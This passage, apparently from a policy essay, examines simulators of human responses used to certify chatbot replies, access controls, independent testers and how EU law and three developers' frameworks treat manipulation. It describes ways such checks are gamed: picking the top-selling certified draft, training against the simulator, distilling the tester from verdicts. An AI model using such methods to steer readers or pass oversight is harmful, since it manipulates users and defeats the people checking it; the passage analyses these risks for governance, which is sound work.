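| 0.7 | 4.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 0.9 | 5.8 points | None |

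In the first row, denying all access keeps 2.6 points from the manipulator. If 2% of texts fail, verdict-only access would let the manipulator reach 4.4 points, recovering about 1.1 of those 2.6. Controls are therefore worth having while the operator's simulator is much better than the open ones, but they lose their value as the gap narrows.

Recent comparisons suggest that open models are already close behind closed ones at simulating people. Park and colleagues gave an open Qwen model and Claude Opus 5.5 the same interviews and surveys. Without extra training, Qwen predicted 69.0% of people's survey answers correctly, compared with 72.8% for Claude. After training on other participants' answers, Qwen was more accurate than Claude. Someone who can collect a few hundred people's answers on one subject may therefore be able to train an open model to predict answers on that subject more accurately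 than a leading closed model.

Zhou and colleagues' open model is small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It averaged 64.6 out of 100 across 23 simulation tasks, while GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged between 64.8 and 65.5. It did slightly worse than those models at predicting people's answers in social science experiments, scoring 75.1 against their 77.2 to 78.0. An ordinary Qwen model of the same size scored 73.6 on that task, so much of the ability was available without any special training.

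Chiron's predictions of experimental effects correlated with the measured effects at 0.87, compared with 0.54 to 0.70 for four general models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Chiron predicted the direction of an effect correctly 90.5% of the time, compared with 79% to 83% for the others. If anyone can download a model this good, there is little reason to restrict access to a certifier that performs no better.

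The developers ran these tests themselves and had trained the specialised models on similar tasks. Open models also don't lead on every test. On Wang and colleagues' measure of how well a model combines several psychological patterns, Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 85.1%, while the larger of their two models scored 73.6%. Closed models may therefore still have some lead, and it may vary with the kind of simulation.

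The duration of such a lead is hard to estimate because general measures of how far open models lag behind closed ones mainly test skills such as mathematics and programming, not simulating people. Zhou and colleagues' model nearly matched closed models that were current when it appeared, which suggests a lag of less than a year on their benchmark. If the lag were similar for predicting the effects of messages, access controls would protect any one version of a certifier's simulator for months rather than years.

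A lead based on private data could last longer. A company that had run hundreds of trials of its chatbot on real people would have records that open developers could not easily reproduce. Zhou and colleagues relied on public datasets, and Ye and colleagues relied partly on published summaries, so the available material limited how far both could improve their models. To keep its lead, the company would have to protect its trial data as carefully as its weights.

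Platforms could use even a delay of a few months to learn which kinds of message a better simulator makes more effective, and to prepare their moderators before manipulators have an equally good model. But the operator should regularly compare its simulator with the best open ones and relax its controls when the difference disappears. Controls kept after that point would not hinder manipulators, who could use an open model instead, but would still leave researchers who wanted to check the certifier with only its verdicts.

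## Keeping the operator of a simulator from misusing it

Quotas, vetting and verdict-only access restrict outsiders, but the operator can run its own simulator as often as it likes and see every score. This gives a chatbot company a conflict of interest, because it would use the simulator to keep its chatbot's replies harmless but may earn more when those replies keep people talking, sell them something or please an advertiser.

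### How a certified reply can still steer its reader

Suppose a chatbot recommends products and its operator earns a commission on each sale. The chatbot drafts 20 replies to every question, and the certifier passes all 20. The operator then uses the simulator again to predict how likely the reader is to buy after each draft, and sends the draft with the highest prediction. If the drafts' true effects on the chance of a purchase have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and r is 0.5, choosing drafts this way raises that chance by about 1.9 percentage points compared with sending a random draft. Over ten million replies, that is about 187,000 extra purchases. Every reply has a valid certificate, because the safety specification forbids harm but does not restrict selling.

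Readers see only the reply they receive, so an auditor would need the 19 discarded drafts to detect whether the operator chooses replies for their predicted sales. If the operator ignored predicted sales, it would send the draft with the highest prediction about 50 times in 1,000. If it chose by predicted sales alone, it would send that draft every time. But helpful replies may also sell better, so a figure of 150 in 1,000 would be hard to interpret. The operator could also train the chatbot against the simulator, much as El and Zou trained models to write sales pitches. Every draft would then sell well, and an auditor would learn little from the discarded ones.

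In *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, Chaudhary and Penn (2024) argue that advertising has shaped the development of LLMs from early on. They note that Microsoft promised "new value for advertisers" in February 2023, while adding an LLM to its Bing search engine. They also discuss Cicero, an AI agent Meta built to play the negotiation board game Diplomacy. Cicero models other players' intentions and uses this to choose what to tell them. In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues divided the risks of language models into observed and anticipated ones. Chaudhary and Penn consider this division outdated because the risks classed as anticipated have either already appeared or could appear without further invention.

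Companies already sell access to simulated audiences. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) cite a *Wall Street Journal* profile of one such company, Aaru, with a headline calling it a billion-dollar start-up. They write that many of these products are designed for short-term marketing and design questions, use proprietary agents that outsiders cannot inspect, and offer little help in checking accuracy or uncertainty. These limits would make the products unsuitable for certification, but a customer who only wants the best of ten slogans can tolerate them. An operator that had built a better simulator for certification could sell its predictions to the same customers.

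### Giving the human models to an independent tester

Critch and Krueger propose that an independent safety-testing institution hold the precise models of people, instead of the company with the conflict of interest. The institution would use the models to build simulated tests for AI systems made by others. Developers would submit their systems without ever seeing the models. This removes one opportunity for manipulation, but the reason Critch and Krueger give is that developers who hold the test model can tune their systems to pass. They compare such a developer to a student who knows the exam questions and so doesn't need to learn the rest of the course.

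In the earlier example of answers about blood pressure tablets, with r at 0.9, the certifier passes 40% of answers, and about 0.9% of those are harmful. About 1 in 85 harmful answers gets through. Suppose a company profits from harmful answers and can recognise them from its own sales data. If an independent tester holds the simulator, the company has to submit about 85 harmful answers to get one approved, and the tester sees the other 84 fail. If the company holds the simulator, it can test all 85 in private and submit only the one that passes.

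Withholding the model works only if developers can't rebuild it. Critch and Krueger say that the test models must not be "derivable" by anyone but the testers. Open-weight simulators make this harder, because a model trained on the same public data as the tester's will probably share some of its mistakes. A company could test its answers on the open model and submit only those that pass.

The tester would also need funding. If each developer chose and paid its own tester, testers would compete to be lenient. Bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and before the 2008 financial crisis those agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed in value. Paying for tests through a levy on all developers, and having a regulator assign the tester, would weaken the incentive to be lenient. Luo and colleagues ask for a similar separation in government, where whoever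 commissions a simulation should not control its validation.

A tester that holds the simulator becomes its operator and could misuse it too. A commercial tester might sell predictions to advertisers, and a state agency might use them to find the messages that best discourage opposition voters. One precaution is to divide control, so that no employee can run a query alone and a separate body keeps the query log. AI companies already protect their models in similar ways. Anthropic, for example, reports two-party controls with access checks for each user. Another body could test the simulator's accuracy by comparing its predictions with effects measured on people, but this would not reveal whether the operator had secretly searched for manipulative messages, because only the log would show that.

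A thief who copied the weights would defeat both purposes of the arrangement. Manipulators would gain the most accurate simulator available, and developers who obtained a copy could practise for the test. The tester could restore the test by replacing the model, but manipulators would still have the stolen one. Keeping one excellent simulator in one place also makes that place a more attractive target. The tester could reduce the damage from a theft by keeping several narrower models on separate systems, though each would cover fewer kinds of harm.

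### Certifying every message as it is sent

Critch and Krueger describe tests of whole AI systems, with a regulator using the results to decide whether to allow each system. The developer gets one verdict per system, which reveals very little about the simulator. The test can't certify each reply, and the developer may change the system afterwards.

To check every reply, the developer would have to send each draft to the tester, along with information about the reader, and wait for a verdict. The tester could keep its model's weights private but would have to share the verdicts, because the chatbot needs them to determine whether to write another draft. A service that sends ten million replies a day would collect as many verdicts. Kolluri and colleagues needed only 2.9 million human responses to improve their simulators considerably, so a developer could probably train a useful imitation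 of the tester's model within weeks, at least for the harms it checks.

The tester could hide some of this information by rejecting a few harmless replies at random. If 2% of replies fail and the tester also rejects 2% of the others, about half of all rejections are random, and no additional harmful replies get through. This slows the developer down, but a developer with ten million examples a day can average out the noise. The tester could instead receive several drafts and forward one directly to the reader. But the chatbot needs the draft the reader saw to continue the conversation, so the tester would have to run the rest of the conversation too. The tester would then have a record of everything people told the chatbot.

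Run-time certification can therefore be done without giving the developer the simulator, but it requires giving the developer a form of verdict-only access on a very large scale. This is still better than letting the developer hold the weights, because the developer couldn't ask the certifier which draft would sell best, and the tester could see from its log if the developer submitted unusual numbers of harmful drafts.

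### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The law could also restrict what an operator does with a simulator. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits selling, putting into service or using an AI system that steers people through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision. It also prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both prohibitions apply only if the system's objective or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

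A regulator therefore doesn't have to wait for the harm to happen, or prove that the company meant to distort anyone's behaviour. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Its significance depends on factors such as severity, scale, duration and how vulnerable the people affected are. The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, and don't treat personalised advertising as manipulative in itself.

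The herbal remedy company would probably break these rules if its chatbot falsely told people they could stop taking their tablets, because the claim is deceptive and the likely harm is serious. The chatbot that earns commission would probably not break them, because its replies might all be true and buying an unnecessary kettle is not significant harm. The list of vulnerabilities also omits recent bereavement, and it would cover a gambling addiction only if the addiction amounted to a disability or came with a social or economic situation that the law recognises.

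Owning a simulator does not breach Article 5 of the EU AI Act, because a simulator that only makes predictions does not influence anyone. The prohibition can apply when an AI system delivers the chosen message. If an employee reads the simulator's ranking and sends the top message by ordinary email, a court might have to decide whether the company has used an AI system that deploys a manipulative technique.

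The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the limit is €70 million. If prohibited steering earns that company an extra €20 million and the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected fine is at most €7 million, so the steering is still profitable. Since the search happens in private, the chance of detection may matter more than the size of the fine.

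### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses risks earlier, while a company is still developing a model. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The manipulation it covers is the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs across large populations or among important decision-makers, including through personalised targeting.

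Signatories must decide whether to develop, release and use a model based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares company policies. The institute's companion document, *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), lists duties that include reducing risks throughout a model's life and securing it against unauthorised release. These duties cover possession of a model more than Article 5 does, because a signatory has to protect a dangerous model before anyone uses it.

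But companies sign the code voluntarily, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the AI Act, according to the code's text as reproduced online by Alexander Zacherl. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training Zhou and colleagues' simulator, which has 8 billion parameters, probably took far fewer. A specialised simulator can therefore predict readers better than a giant model and still fall outside the chapter. An operator that used a giant model as a simulator would be covered, but the code concerns risks on the scale of a society, and persuading people to buy slightly more is unlikely to qualify.

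### How three developers treat persuasion

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a capability level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts, and this can reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. The level is "exploratory" and may change as research progresses, such as Google DeepMind's (2026) own experiments on manipulation. The latest version of the framework that Google DeepMind listed in July 2026 was version 3.1, from April.

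The framework defines misuse as harm by "threat actors" who use a deployed or stolen model. Once a model reaches the manipulation level, the framework requires safeguards on its use only for external deployment, not for internal deployment or further development. Google DeepMind judges its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, adequate against misuse by insiders. These controls might stop an employee from selling predictions to a political campaign, but they aren't designed to stop the company itself from using the model to increase its revenue.

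To prevent theft, Google DeepMind recommends security against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. It decided against costlier protection partly because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. That reasoning is weaker for a certifier's simulator, because a thief could use it privately for years against people who didn't know what to defend themselves against.

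OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. The first version of its Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a category of severe risk, and set the critical threshold at a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped the category. OpenAI said persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society as a whole, but denied that this excused OpenAI from tracking it. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory matter. In the same article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models,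 which are models given extra training for a purpose. Most of the specialised simulators and trained persuaders described so far are fine-tuned models.

OpenAI addressed harmful manipulation again in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. The framework defines the risk as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, for example through influence operations or election interference. It sets capability tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often suits this risk better than testing before release, because many influence operations depend on how people use a model. Monitoring can catch a customer who runs a propaganda campaign, but if OpenAI ran the search itself, it would be monitoring its own conduct. OpenAI says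 that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Anthropic also separates its voluntary policy from its legal compliance. In July 2026, it said the capability thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. It covers manipulation instead in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet California's law and other requirements. Anthropic says that law requires frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

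Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on external review, including how to select reviewers and what access to give them. These reviewers could in principle inspect how a company used a simulator internally. But the reviews concern the company's reports on catastrophic risk, which would not obviously cover using a simulator to find the reply that earns the most commission.

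### Preconditions for using simulations in government

In an April 2026 paper for a workshop on simulating policy with LLM agents, Luo and colleagues give two examples of dual use. A simulation of the crowd at a large event could improve evacuation plans or show an attacker how to cause the most harm. A simulation of immigrants could help design better services, or help a hostile government find the most effective way to exclude and deport them. In both cases, the danger depends on who has power over the people the model represents.

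One of three proposed preconditions is that officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings. Historical data on these groups partly reflect past discrimination, so a simulation can match the data and still mislead. Developers should also check the simulation against what members of these groups report, and disclose the behaviour it can't capture.

Another proposal is that nobody should simulate a population without its participation. Affected people should help choose the scenarios, assumptions and outcomes before developers build the model, and should have a formal chance to dispute the interpretation before it informs a recommendation. For a certifier, this might mean that people recovering from addiction help decide which texts count as harmful to them. Participation would be harder to arrange for people who don't know or won't admit that they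 belong to the group.

The remaining precondition is accountability. The official record should name whoever commissioned the simulation, chose its scenarios and validated it, and people affected by the result should be able to challenge it. Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish and keep updating reports on how they built each simulation, who should interpret it, and where it succeeded or failed. A chatbot company's report would have to list every use of the simulator, including marketing. The company could leave out its marketing searches, so someone independent would need to compare the report with the logs.

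The paper's proposal has no legal force, and it limits how simulations may inform consequential decisions, not the technology itself. Luo and colleagues expect governments to adopt simulations slowly, and think voluntary rules can work while the community of developers and users is small. There is less reason to expect this in marketing, where companies already have customers and a competitor can gain by ignoring the rules.

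The table shows how far each rule reaches.

| Rule | Possessing a simulator | Using a simulator | Is proof of actual harm necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Not covered | Covered if an AI system manipulates people or exploits listed vulnerabilities | No, but significant harm must at least be likely |
| EU code of practice | Covered for signatories' most capable models | Covered for the same models | No |
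| Google DeepMind's framework | Security for models that reach the manipulation level | Safeguards required for external deployment only | No |
| OpenAI's governance framework | General security for model weights | Mainly monitoring after release | No, but monitoring finds misuse only once it has begun |
| Anthropic's compliance framework | Protection of model weights | Assessment of its frontier models for harmful manipulation | No |
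| Luo and colleagues' preconditions | Not covered | Covered when a simulation informs consequential policy | No |

Data protection law covers possession more than the other rules do, because it applies as soon as an operator holds a model of an identifiable person. But a simulator of a whole population may contain no such model. So a company could own a small population simulator, use it every day to search for the most profitable of its harmless replies, and keep those searches secret without clearly breaking any rule in the table.
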